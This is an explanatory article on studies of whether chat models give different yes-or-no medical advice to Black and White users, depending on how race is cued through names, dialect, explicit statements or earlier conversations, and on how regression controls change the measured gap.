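# Inferred race and yes-or-no medical advice from language models, and how the gap changes with the statistical controls

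## How race can enter a health question put to a chat model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer people's messages. Many of those messages concern health. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) note in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that people now use ChatGPT for practical guidance, including health advice, more often than for anything else. Researchers have found racial disparities in medical decisions by people and by algorithms, and some now check whether chat models give different advice to Black and White users who describe the same symptom.

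A chat model does not see the person typing, so any difference in its advice by race has to come from the text. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, built 4.55 million versions of health questions to study how that happens. In one of them, a user writes, "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days," asks whether to go to the doctor, and tells the model to answer only Yes or No. Nothing in this message points to race, so it serves as a base prompt, to which the researchers add a signal of race, or cue, in four ways.

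Race can enter a health question through the user's name. For example, a line before the question, written as if the chat service had stored a fact about its user, gives the name as Tyrone. Tonneau and colleagues took this format from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT treats users with different names. The user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory feature, and the service had access to a name in about 15 percent of a user's chats at the time. The cue therefore imitates information that models do receive, though in a minority of conversations.

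The explicit cue uses the same memory line to state the user's race and gender directly, as in "User is a Black male." Weeber and colleagues consider such statements less likely in real use than names or earlier messages.

For the dialect cue, the researchers rewrite the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, instead of adding a line. In the weight-loss question, "I have had" becomes "I done had", and the rest stays the same as in the Standard American English (SAE) version.

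The last cue is an earlier conversation. Before mentioning the weight loss, the user has asked whether a 2011 Cadillac Escalade can be converted to run on electricity, and the model has replied. Neither message mentions race. The only link to race is that a Black man wrote the user's message, so any signal comes from his choice of topic and wording. This is the subtlest cue and arguably the most realistic, since every question after the first in a chat follows earlier messages.

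### Self-reported, cued and inferred race

"Race" can mean three different things in this kind of study, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the results comes from confusing them. Self-reported race is the race a real person states in a survey. Cued race is the race the researchers intended a cue to signal. Inferred race is the label (Black, White or Unknown) a model gives when the researchers ask it, in a separate prompt, to guess the user's race.

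The same message can have three different race labels. Suppose a man named Tyrone, whose self-reported race is White, puts the weight-loss question to a service that has stored his name. A researcher who uses "Tyrone" as a signal would record his cued race as Black, and the model, if asked to guess his race, might return Unknown.

The case is invented, but large gaps between cued and inferred race are common. Tonneau and colleagues found that one of their models, LLaMA-3.1 8B, guessed Black for less than one in eight prompts with names meant to signal a Black user. They call cued race "actual race" in their tables, which is an unfortunate label because a memory line that reads "Tyrone" doesn't refer to a real person. Only the conversation cue uses text from real people, and for that cue the researchers used each author's self-reported race as the cued race.

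Even a self-reported label can contain somebody else's judgement. One source of the conversations is the collection described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Participants described their ethnicity in their own words and gave 264 different answers. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo sort these into groups, and it changed "american" to "white". Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand, using a separate answer from the recruitment platform where one existed and otherwise putting unclear cases under "Prefer not to say".

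### Where the cues come from

The questions are based on a corpus that Kearney, Binns and Gal compiled in 2025. Tonneau and colleagues combined each of 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking about care, such as "Should I go to the ER?", to produce 4,440 base prompts.

Tonneau and colleagues took names from three published lists, two based on self-reported race and one on perceived race. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, counted how mortgage applicants with each of 4,250 first names described their race. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, used voter files from six Southern states, where voters report their own race. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names. "Tyrone" is among the Black men's names taken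 from both Tzioumis and Elder and Hayes, in the first case because of how mortgage applicants with that name described their race, and in the second because of how raters perceived it.

Each list is biased in its own way. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* documents that mortgage application data, for example, over-represents White people and under-represents Black and Hispanic people compared with the census. It also raises the possibility that people give a different race on a loan application than on an anonymous census form.

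From each list, Tonneau and colleagues kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women). A model that responds to these names may be responding to class as well as race, or to class instead. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked survey respondents which race they associated with various names. Respondents were more likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha, than if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen or Nia. Tanisha is on two of the experiment's three lists, while Jalen and Nia are on none. Leticia, Mayra and Noemi also look like odd choices for the Black women's names from Elder and Hayes, because many Americans would sooner associate them with Hispanic women.

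The earlier conversations come from two datasets where people chatted with models and marked the replies they preferred. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in five countries and had many of them respond to the same opening prompts. Tonneau and colleagues kept the annotators in the United States and grouped conversations that begin with the same message into sets of four, one from each race-and-gender group, so that the opening topic does not differ by race. Conversations in the other dataset, PRISM, are not matched this way, and its sets of four are artificial groupings. PRISM participants were also told to discuss values and controversies in some of their chats, so their conversations are an unusual sample of what people say to a chatbot. One sample conversation in the study opens with the claim that African Americans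 should receive reparations, and another opens with Coke versus Pepsi. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 sets of four from each dataset.

The researchers produced the AAVE versions with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which they instructed to translate literally and leave content and punctuation unchanged. A native speaker of AAVE reviewed the output. The researchers note that some speakers of AAVE are not Black and many Black Americans do not speak it.

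The explicit cue has 23 phrasings. Eleven describe the user as Black ("African American", "a Black male"), eight describe the user as White, and four omit race and give only gender, or gender and American nationality.

### The rows and the models

The size of the health dataset is the number of base prompts multiplied by the number of versions of each. A list of 200 names gives 200 versions of each base prompt, as do 50 sets of four conversations.

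| What the researchers add | Versions of each base prompt | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Names from Tzioumis | 200 | 888,000 |
| Names from Rosenman, Olivella and Imai | 200 | 888,000 |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 200 | 888,000 |
| Conversations from Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 888,000 |
| Conversations from Kirk and colleagues | 200 | 888,000 |
| Explicit statements | 23 | 102,120 |
| AAVE wording | 1 | 4,440 |
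| Nothing (the base prompt in SAE) | 1 | 4,440 |
| Total | 1,025 | 4,551,000 |

Names and conversations make up almost 98 percent of the dataset's rows, while AAVE makes up about one in a thousand. An average over the whole dataset therefore mostly reflects how a model responds to names and conversations, and even a strong response to AAVE could barely change it.

Tonneau and colleagues gave the prompts to three models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-7B are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine what a model writes, and run them. They were released in 2024 and have about eight and seven billion parameters, respectively. Both are small and a generation old by the standards of December 2026, so the assistants most people now use may not show the same gap in their answers. GPT-5.2, the closed model used for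 comparison, is available only through OpenAI. The researchers used the version of December 11, 2025, and switched off its reasoning, the working-out a model can do before it answers, to save money. They used OpenAI's interface for programmers, where the model may behave differently than in ChatGPT.

All three models ran at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 1 a model draws words in proportion to the probabilities it computes. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer No about one time in five. To see how much this randomness matters, Tonneau and colleagues ran the open-weight models three times, with random seeds 0, 1 and 2. A seed is a number that starts the sequence of random draws, so that someone else can repeat it. The 4,551,000 rows count each prompt once, regardless of how many seeds it was run with.

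OpenAI's interface accepts no seed, and the researchers ran the main experiment on GPT-5.2 once. To check how much its answers varied, they sent it a subsample of the prompts five times. For health questions, the yes rate for each type of cue had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across the five runs. This is small compared with the 20-point difference between the cues with the highest and lowest rates, but it would be large relative to a one-point racial gap.

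### How to read the regressions

Tonneau and colleagues analyse the rows with linear regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several things at once. Five invented prompts illustrate the method. They cover two questions, one about weight loss and one about hiccups, in easy and hard wordings. A model answers each version ten times and guesses the user's race in a separate prompt.

| Question | Wording | Guessed race | Yes answers out of ten |
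|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | Easy | Black | 9 |
| Weight loss | Easy | White | 8 |
| Weight loss | Hard | White | 6 |
| Hiccups | Easy | White | 3 |
| Hiccups | Hard | White | 1 |

Each Yes counts as 1 and each No as 0, so the average over a group of answers is that group's yes rate. The regression works on the probability scale, so a difference of 0.05 means five percentage points more Yes answers.

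Suppose the only variable is the guessed race, and White is the reference category, or baseline. The coefficient for Black is then the yes rate where the model guessed Black (9 out of 10) minus the yes rate where it guessed White (18 out of 40), or 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45.

Most of the 45-point racial gap comes from the two hiccup prompts. Few people need a doctor for hiccups, and the model guessed White for both prompts, which lowers the White group's yes rate. Prompt fixed effects correct for this by giving each question its own baseline, so that only differences between versions of the same question count. The hiccup prompts then contribute nothing to the racial comparison, because the guessed race doesn't vary between them. Within the weight-loss question, the yes rate is 0.90 for the Black guess and averages 0.70 for the two White guesses, so the coefficient drops from 0.45 to 0.20.

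Wording still muddies the comparison. One of the two White-guess versions is hard to read, and hard versions get fewer Yes answers whatever the question. Adding a control means putting this second variable into the regression, so that the coefficient for Black describes the difference at the same level of difficulty. The result is

yes rate = level of the question + 0.10 × (guessed Black) − 0.20 × (hard wording),

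with a level of 0.80 for weight loss and 0.30 for hiccups. The formula reproduces all five rows exactly, which real data never allow. The racial gap has gone from 0.45 to 0.20 to 0.10 without a single answer changing. What changed each time was the comparison.

Even the 0.10 does not prove that the guess caused the extra Yes answers, because some feature of the text that is not in the table could make the model more likely both to guess "Black" and to answer "Yes". Adding a control can also enlarge a coefficient or reverse its sign, if leaving the variable out had hidden a difference instead of creating one.

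In the real dataset, every base prompt comes with the same 1,025 versions, so the cues are spread evenly over the questions. The model's guesses about race may not be spread evenly, because it makes them after reading the whole text, including the symptom. Fixed effects therefore matter particularly for inferred race.

Tonneau and colleagues fit three specifications, all with prompt fixed effects, that differ in their other variables. The first includes only inferred race, with White as the reference category and separate coefficients for Black and Unknown. The second adds cued race, again relative to White, with coefficients for Black and for no cued race. With cued race included, the inferred-race coefficient depends on prompts that share a cued race but lead the model to different guesses, such as two names from the same list of Black men's names, one of which the model labels Black and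 the other White. The third adds the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability score that rises with sentence length and syllables per word. Its coefficient gives the change in the yes rate for each additional grade.

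## What a "yes" measures

A positive coefficient in Tonneau and colleagues' regressions means only that the models answered "Yes" more often. Whether anyone got better advice depends on the question and on who needed care.

### Where the questions come from

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, wrote the original questions to test whether models give the same answers to people of different identities. Each medical question gives a symptom and its duration, then asks one of four things: whether to go to the doctor, go to the emergency room, ignore the symptoms, or treat them at home. In one, a user who has had a fever for a few weeks asks whether, "based on professional medical standards," to go to the emergency room. A question to which a model always answers Yes can't reveal much about how it treats different people, so for each symptom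 the researchers kept the duration and kind of request for which a model was most evenly split between Yes and No. This left 102 medical questions per model.

Tonneau and colleagues made their base prompts by keeping the symptoms and having GPT-5.2 write 24 new questions about seeking care. Pairing each symptom with all 24 questions undoes the earlier selection, because it brings back questions that a model answers with certainty. The new prompts printed in the paper also omit the phrase about professional medical standards. They read more like what a person would type, but they no longer specify which standard to apply.

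One doctor reviewed the original medical questions to check that the user's need for care did not depend on their race, gender or other demographic characteristics. For some symptoms, it can. Sickle cell disease, for example, is far more common among Black Americans than among White Americans, so a doctor might have good reason to take repeated attacks of bone pain more seriously in a Black patient. A model that did the same would show a medically justified racial gap. The review is meant to exclude such cases, so that there is no medical reason to advise Black and White users differently.

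This relies heavily on one doctor's judgement, and Tonneau and colleagues report no further medical review of the 24 new questions. The judgement probably still applies in most cases, because it concerns the symptom more than the phrasing.

The doctor's review also does not establish which answer is right. A doctor can be confident that a two-day headache calls for the same advice whoever has it and still be unsure what that advice should be. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) changed details such as the patient's gender or ethnicity in medical board exam questions, and filtered the changes so that the clinical answer stayed the same. Exam questions have answer keys, so a researcher can count how often a model is wrong about each group. Tonneau and colleagues had no answer key for their prompts and compared only how the answers changed with the cue.

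### Counterfactual fairness

The standard behind this comparison is counterfactual fairness: a decision about a person should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. Kearney and colleagues describe the usual experiment, in which researchers change only something associated with identity, such as a name, and see whether the model's decision changes. For a health question *q*, the condition is

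P(Yes | *q*, Black cue) = P(Yes | *q*, White cue).

Demographic independence is what makes equality the right target. Without it, a model could satisfy the equation and still give one group bad advice.

But a cue is an imperfect stand-in for the counterfactual. Replacing "Tyrone" with "Todd" changes one word, but that word may suggest class and age as well as race. When the cue is an earlier conversation, replacing it changes everything that leads up to the question. If a user who has been asking about cars gets different advice about the same symptom from one who has been asking about recipes, the model is being inconsistent, but race may not be the reason.

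An average gap can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. If a model says Yes to Black-cued users 10 points more often for half the symptoms and 10 points less often for the other half, it violates the condition on every question, but its average gap is zero. Kearney and colleagues therefore report two scores. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, in either direction. Bias measures how consistently the differences run in the same direction across questions. The coefficients that Tonneau and colleagues estimate are closer to the bias score, because they average over all 4,440 base prompts, so opposite differences cancel.

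A gap by inferred race is less direct evidence about counterfactual fairness than a gap between cues. The researchers can change a cue and leave the rest of the prompt alone, but they can't assign the race the model infers, so a gap by inferred race does not by itself show that the model violates counterfactual fairness.

### Over-referral and under-referral

Suppose 1,000 White users and 1,000 Black users describe the same mix of symptoms to a model. The model answers Yes, advising the user to seek care, to 800 of the White users (80 percent) and 850 of the Black users (85 percent). This difference of 50 people per thousand is a gap of 5 percentage points, or a coefficient of 0.05.

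The model can be wrong in two ways. Over-referral is sending someone who doesn't need care to a doctor, which takes time and money and can lead to unnecessary tests. Under-referral is telling someone who needs care to stay home. Different mixes of these errors can produce the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model serves Black users better, or even that it errs on the side of caution with them. Suppose that 300 people in each group need care. The table gives one possible breakdown for the White users and three for the Black users, all invented and all with the same 5-point gap.

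| | Need care, told Yes | Need care, told No (under-referral) | Don't need care, told Yes (over-referral) | Don't need care, told No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White users | 280 | 20 | 520 | 180 |
| Black users, case A | 300 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| Black users, case B | 280 | 20 | 570 | 130 |
| Black users, case C | 260 | 40 | 590 | 110 |

In case A, the model says Yes to every Black user who needs care but misses 20 White users who do. That difference accounts for 20 of the 50 extra Yes answers Black users get, and the other 30 go to people who could have stayed at home. In case B, all 50 go to people who could have stayed at home. Case C is the worst, because the model says Yes to Black users more often and still misses twice as many who need care. The yes rate alone can't distinguish between these cases, and neither can a regression on it, however many prompts are included.

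Telling a harmful change in advice from an improvement requires a judgement about who needs care. KevinMD's *AI bias in health care reads the writer not the symptom* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which an MIT team added typos, extra spaces, hedging and informal language to patients' messages. The changes made models 7 to 9 percent more likely to recommend staying at home, even when the patient needed care. Clinicians who read the same messages did not change their recommendations. Because the comparison takes need into account, a rise in stay-at-home advice can count as harm. A similar rise in "No" answers in the data of Tonneau and colleagues might be harmful or might be an improvement.

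The conversion to people per thousand also assumes that real users ask about the same things as the dataset, in the same proportions. The 185 symptom descriptions count equally, however common the symptom is. Some people will also ignore the advice when the answer is "Yes", and others can't afford to follow it.

### The doctor, the emergency room or home

The 24 questions ask about different things. A Yes to "Should I go to the ER?" calls for more serious symptoms than a Yes to "Should I go to the doctor?", and for many symptoms the best advice is No to the first and Yes to the second. Every Yes still counts equally in the yes rate.

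Very different behaviour can therefore produce the same average gap. If four of the 24 questions were about the emergency room, a 30-point gap on those four and none on the other 20 would average 5 points (4 × 30 / 24). So would a 5-point gap on every question. In the first case the model recommends the emergency room to one group far more often, while in the second it is slightly more likely to recommend care of any kind to that group. Prompt fixed effects don't distinguish the two cases, because the regression still estimates one racial gap for all the questions. Separate regressions for doctor and emergency-room questions would show the difference.

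Two of the four original kinds of request are harder to interpret because a "yes" means less care. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the original questions, gives an example in which a user who has had difficulty staying asleep for several days asks, "should I treat myself at home instead of seeing a doctor?" Kearney and colleagues therefore scored whether the model recommended seeking help, regardless of whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

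Tonneau and colleagues use the word "yes" as their outcome, which they call "affirmative response." They describe the 24 questions as being about seeking care, and the two they print, on going to the doctor and going to the ER, fit that description. The paper doesn't list the other 22 or mention recoding any reversed questions, where "yes" would mean not seeking care. If some of them were reversed, every coefficient would need to be rechecked.

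Let *g* be the true gap in advice to seek care, the same for every question, and let *r* be the share of reversed questions. On the ordinary questions the gap in Yes answers is *g*, and on the reversed ones it is −*g*. The average is

(1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *g* = (1 − 2*r*) × *g*.

If six of the 24 questions were reversed, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 2.5. With 12 reversed, the measured gap would be zero, and with more than 12 it would change sign. The same factor would apply to the coefficients for cued race and readability, so a whole column of results could shrink or change sign together. If the true gap varied between kinds of question, even a few reversed questions could change the sign of a small coefficient.

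GPT-5.2's answers suggest that reversed questions, where Yes means staying at home, are not a serious worry. On a subsample of 150 health prompts for each of eight cue conditions, one of them with no cue, it answered Yes 72 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the condition. A model that gives consistent advice can't say Yes both to seeing a doctor and to staying at home instead, so if six of the 24 questions were reversed, it could answer Yes at most 75 percent of the time. A rate of 92 percent allows for at most one reversed question, or perhaps two given the small sample, unless GPT-5.2 often contradicts itself. Most likely, Yes means seeking care in all or nearly all of the questions, so that a positive coefficient means more advice to seek care.

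Yes is the answer that recommends a doctor on all 24 questions, so a model that is more willing to say Yes to one group, whatever the question, will seem to recommend more care to that group. This matters because models may be more agreeable with some users than with others. Kearney and colleagues guarded against the problem by reversing some questions, so that "Yes" and "No" were uncorrelated with seeking care. Extra agreement then raises the care score on some questions and lowers it on others.

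### When the model may say only Yes or No

A model that must reply with one word can't ask for details or attach conditions to its advice. A doctor who received a message about two days of unexplained weight loss would probably ask how much weight the person had lost and whether they had a fever or a change in appetite. The doctor might then suggest waiting a week and describe the signs that would mean coming in sooner.

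Restricting the model to yes or no makes millions of answers easy to compare, but it can both hide differences and create them. Two users may both get a "Yes" when the model, answering freely, would have given one a careful explanation and the other a curt instruction. Studies of free-text medical advice look for such differences. A model that would have given both users the same sensible reply, such as "wait a few days, then call your doctor," may also answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other when forced to choose. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their format leaves out explanation, tone and safety advice, and they cite earlier evidence that models can behave differently when they answer freely.

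Even with one-word answers, the measured gap depends on how researchers collect them. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.80 with one cue and 0.85 with another. Kearney and colleagues read such probabilities directly from the model, so they would see the 5-point difference. Tonneau and colleagues draw answers at random according to the probabilities, and would recover the difference over many prompts. Neplenbroek and colleagues always take the model's most likely answer, which is "Yes" in both cases, so they would find no difference on this question. If the probabilities were 0.48 and 0.53, their method would record a switch from "No" to "Yes". Gaps of the same size in different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

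A high yes rate leaves little room for another cue to raise it. At GPT-5.2's highest rate, 92 percent, another cue could add at most 8 points. If the White rate is already that high, the Black/White outcome ratio can't rise above about 1.08. The effect of a given coefficient on the number of people told No also depends on the baseline. With a coefficient of 0.05, going from 50 to 55 percent reduces that number from 500 to 450 per thousand, a drop of one tenth, while going from 90 to 95 percent cuts it in half, from 100 to 50. For anyone worried about patients who stay at home when they shouldn't, the second could be a much bigger change.

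Questions with an almost certain answer also shrink the average gap. If a model answers Yes to 60 percent of the base prompts regardless of the cue, those prompts contribute a gap of zero. An average gap of 2 points would then mean a 5-point gap on the remaining 40 percent, where the model's answer is uncertain.

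## Differences by users' self-reported race in real conversations

When a health question follows a real user's conversation, a model's advice differs slightly depending on that user's self-reported race. Kearney and colleagues found this with two models in 2025. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with three other models in 2026 and also found differences between demographic groups. The teams disagree about how much these differences matter and what causes them.

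### Putting a real conversation before the question

Kearney and colleagues took all 8,011 conversations in PRISM, written by 1,396 people, and added each of 102 medical questions to the end of each one, making 817,122 prompts for each model. A model might read an exchange about Coke and Pepsi and then a question about a two-day headache. The medical questions are the same for everyone, so any difference in the answers has to come from the conversation.

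The models were Meta's Llama3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, both open-weight and several times larger than LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The researchers recorded the probability that a model would answer "Yes" to each prompt. When they report that a model answers two groups differently, they mean that this probability differs, and many of the users would still get the same answer.

Comparing only the averages for Black and White users could mislead, because PRISM participants also differ in age and gender, had several conversations each, and talked to 21 different models. The researchers therefore used a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression for data with repeated measurements from the same source. It has ordinary coefficients for ethnicity (with White as the reference category), age, gender, and type of conversation (unguided, about values, or about something controversial). It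 also has random effects, which give each user and each language model its own baseline, on the assumption that these baselines vary around a common average.

The sensitivity and bias scores come from two versions of this regression. For sensitivity, the researchers ran it separately on each question. A question counts as sensitive if the difference between Black and White users has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear less than one time in 20 if the groups did not differ. For bias, they ran one regression on all the medical questions, with the probability that the model recommends seeking care as the outcome.

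### The medical results by ethnicity

Llama3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. Across all questions, it more often advised Black users to seek care. Both models tended to recommend care more often to non-White users than to White users with the same symptoms, except that they recommended it less often to users of mixed ethnicity.

The strongest medical bias in the study was related to gender, not race. Qwen3 was significantly less likely to recommend care to non-binary users than to men. Older users also got advice to see a doctor less often than younger users. The two models were mostly biased in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.68 between their medical bias scores across all the demographic groups.

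Testing 102 questions at the 5 percent level should produce about five significant differences by chance, and the paper doesn't mention a correction for this. Llama3 showed far more, nearly 50. But the same conversations precede every question, so the 102 results are not independent. If the Black participants happened to discuss topics that make a model more cautious, many questions would show significant differences at once.

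A bigger problem with reading the result as a finding about Black Americans is that the vast majority of Black participants in PRISM are from Africa, and the vast majority of participants from Africa are Black. The regression for ethnicity doesn't control for region, and could hardly do so when the two overlap this much. It therefore compares a largely African group with White users from elsewhere. The two groups may differ in their English, their interests and their familiarity with chatbots.

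Kearney and colleagues also did not examine which features of the conversations influenced the models' answers. They note that some users may have stated who they are. This is probably a minor factor, since Neplenbroek and colleagues report that such statements are very rare in these conversations.

### From log-odds to percentage points

The bias scores are in log-odds. The odds of a Yes are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No, so a probability of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians use this scale because it has no upper or lower limit, so a regression on it cannot predict a probability above 1 or below 0.

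A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. For small coefficients, the change in the probability *p* is roughly

change in *p* ≈ *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The paper plots its medical coefficients on an axis marked at −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so 0.05 is a fair guide to how large they get. The table converts a coefficient of 0.05 into percentage points.

| Rate of advice to seek care for White users | Rate for the other group, with a coefficient of 0.05 | Difference in percentage points |
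|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.2% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 80.8% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 95.2% | 0.2 |

A coefficient of 0.05 here means a difference of about one percentage point at most, or roughly 12 more people per thousand advised to seek care. In a linear regression on the probability scale, it would mean five points. A five-point gap here, around a probability of 50%, would need a coefficient of about 0.20.

A model can treat two groups differently on nearly half the questions and still show an average gap of about one point, for two reasons. First, thousands of conversations make even very small differences detectable, so a question can count as sensitive when the probability of Yes has moved only from 50 to 51 percent. Second, differences in opposite directions add to the sensitivity score but cancel in the bias score.

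Even the one-point gap is less certain than it looks. The researchers dropped the random effect for user from the combined regression because its estimated variance was close to zero and it often kept the calculation from converging. They also describe no random effect for conversation, although every conversation appears with all 102 questions. If some conversations push the answers to many questions in the same direction, the regression has much less independent information than its number of rows suggests, and its confidence intervals are too narrow.

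### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some conversations do push many answers in the same direction. They tested three open-weight models, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. All three are smaller than either model in the earlier study, and only Qwen3.6 is newer than both. Besides PRISM, they used 26,521 English conversations from Zhang and colleagues' dataset, about half by participants in the United States and half by participants in India.

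The researchers drew 50 medical questions at random from the earlier benchmark and recorded the word each model actually produced. They averaged the 50 answers for each conversation into a percentage, then averaged these percentages across each participant's conversations. To compare groups, they used analysis of variance, which tests whether the group averages differ by more than expected from the variation within groups. They also corrected for the number of tests to make false positives less likely.

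Medicine had 15 significant differences, the fewest of the five subjects. Legal questions had 18, and salaries, politics and government benefits had 25 each. The 15 come from 48 medical tests (three models, each with 16 combinations of a dataset and a demographic attribute). Most of these attributes, such as age and religion, have nothing to do with race, although ethnicity was among the four that made the most difference across all subjects.

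The significant differences were small. Among the subjects with yes-or-no questions, the average gap between the two most distinct groups ranged from 0.75 percentage points for legal questions to 2.52 for benefits questions. The largest single gap, also for benefits, was 4.92 points, or about two and a half of the 50 questions. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for medicine, but the average medical gap must be between 0.75 and 2.52 points, and no single medical gap reached 4.92. A significant gap between Black and White users can't be larger than the gap between the two most distinct ethnic groups, so the same upper limits apply to it.

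By contrast, the answers after two individual conversations could differ by as much as 50 points. Someone who asked the same 50 questions after a different conversation might get a different answer to half of them.

This matters for any study that compares groups using only a few conversations. Weeber and colleagues sampled five PRISM conversations for each demographic attribute and did not control what the messages were about. In a group of five, replacing one conversation with another that shifts the answers by 50 points would move the group's average by 10 points, twice the largest gap Neplenbroek and colleagues found between any two groups.

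A third experiment uses only Americans' conversations, which avoids the mixing of race and continent in PRISM. It is part of the study with the 4.55 million health prompts, whose later version is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). When the cue is an earlier conversation, the Black/White outcome ratios tend to be close to 1, so there is little or no average difference. However, each of the two datasets supplies only 100 conversations by Black users and 100 by White users. Because single conversations can affect the results considerably, that is a small sample for detecting a one-point gap, however many health questions follow each conversation.

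### Whether a model can tell who wrote a conversation

A gap between groups could arise because the model infers who the user is and adjusts its advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model makes this inference.

In the first test, Kimi K2.6, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, read PRISM conversations and chose each user's ethnicity from four options: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. It scored 68.4 on micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when every conversation gets exactly one label. Always answering "White" would have scored 73.2.

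Kimi's guesses may still have reflected some information in the text. Random guessing would have scored 25, and a model that correctly identifies some Black users can still do worse than "always White" if it mislabels more White users than that. Kimi also refused to answer for 530 conversations, mostly on controversial subjects, and those may be among the more revealing ones. Still, a capable model that tried to identify a user's race from one conversation would often be wrong.

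A model's answers to direct questions may not reflect what affects its advice, so the researchers also looked inside Gemma and LLaMA-3.1 8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the user from the numbers a network computes while processing text. If a probe succeeds, the network contains that information in an easily readable form. The researchers tested the probes on people whose conversations were not used to train the probes, so that a probe couldn't succeed by identifying individuals.

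The probes generally did better than chance, but not by much. When they classified users into two groups of equal size, such as Black and White users, the best F1 scores were around 70, where guessing would give about 50. They predicted English proficiency better than ethnicity or any other attribute. With all the groups included at their real sizes, the best scores were only around 40.

The probes' weak results make it unlikely that the models clearly represent the user's race in an ordinary conversation. Race could still have some influence, because a faint signal that affects a few borderline answers could be enough to produce a gap as small as one point. Even a successful probe would not have shown that a model uses information about race when it gives advice.

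### Conversation topic as the stronger predictor

Neplenbroek and colleagues then looked for other features of a conversation that might predict the advice. Their regression included the user's demographics and many properties of the text, such as its topic, the emotions expressed, politeness, readability and length. They used ElasticNet, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero to keep a regression with hundreds of variables from fitting noise.

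Topic had a larger influence than demographics. For the medical results, the table shows the size of the largest coefficient for any topic and for any demographic group, and how much the influence of demographics changed when the researchers added topic to the regression.

| Conversations | Model | Largest topic coefficient | Largest demographic coefficient | Change in demographic influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
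| PRISM | Gemma 3 12B | 1.34 | 0.28 | −9% |
| PRISM | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 5.71 | 0.68 | −28% |
| PRISM | Qwen3.6 27B | 3.67 | 0.44 | −20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 6.93 | 0.26 | −35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 11.80 | 0.38 | −29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.6 27B | 14.13 | 0.63 | −25% |

The models recommended seeing a doctor more often after conversations about pets, abortion or adventurous holidays, and less often after requests for creative writing or talk about managing relationships. A risky holiday might lead a model to give more cautious advice about a symptom, but the researchers have no intuitive explanation for the effect of pets.

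Topic can produce a gap between groups even if the model has no information about who is writing. If a topic changes the advice and one group raises it more often, that group's average changes too. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a proxy for demographics in this sense. In PRISM, Black users raise religion and spirituality more often than others do, while White users talk less about managing relationships. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* also documents links between topic and demographics, although people with many different backgrounds wrote about every topic.

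The examples they give, however, point in the opposite direction from Kearney and colleagues' result. Talk about relationships makes a model less likely to recommend a doctor, and White users talk about relationships less. That should give White users slightly more advice to seek care, but in the earlier study they got less. The example of pets is similar. People in Europe and the Americas mention animals more often, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that they also get more advice to see a doctor. Almost all the African participants are Black, so this seems at odds with the finding that models send Black users to the doctor more often. It isn't a direct contradiction, because the models are different and the regional comparison also includes Asia and Oceania. But it suggests that the direction of such a small gap may differ between models.

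The table also overstates how much stronger topic is than the demographic attributes. The conversations from Zhang and colleagues have 560 topics and only a handful of demographic attributes, and the largest of several hundred coefficients will tend to be large. Each topic covers at most 233 conversations, so a topic with a very large coefficient may still account for little of the variation.

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of PRISM users and measured how far apart the model's answers to them were, depending on whether the two shared a topic and whether they shared a demographic group. For every model and every subject, including medicine, pairs with different topics were further apart than pairs with the same topic. The figures they print in the text are for Gemma's salary advice:

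| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

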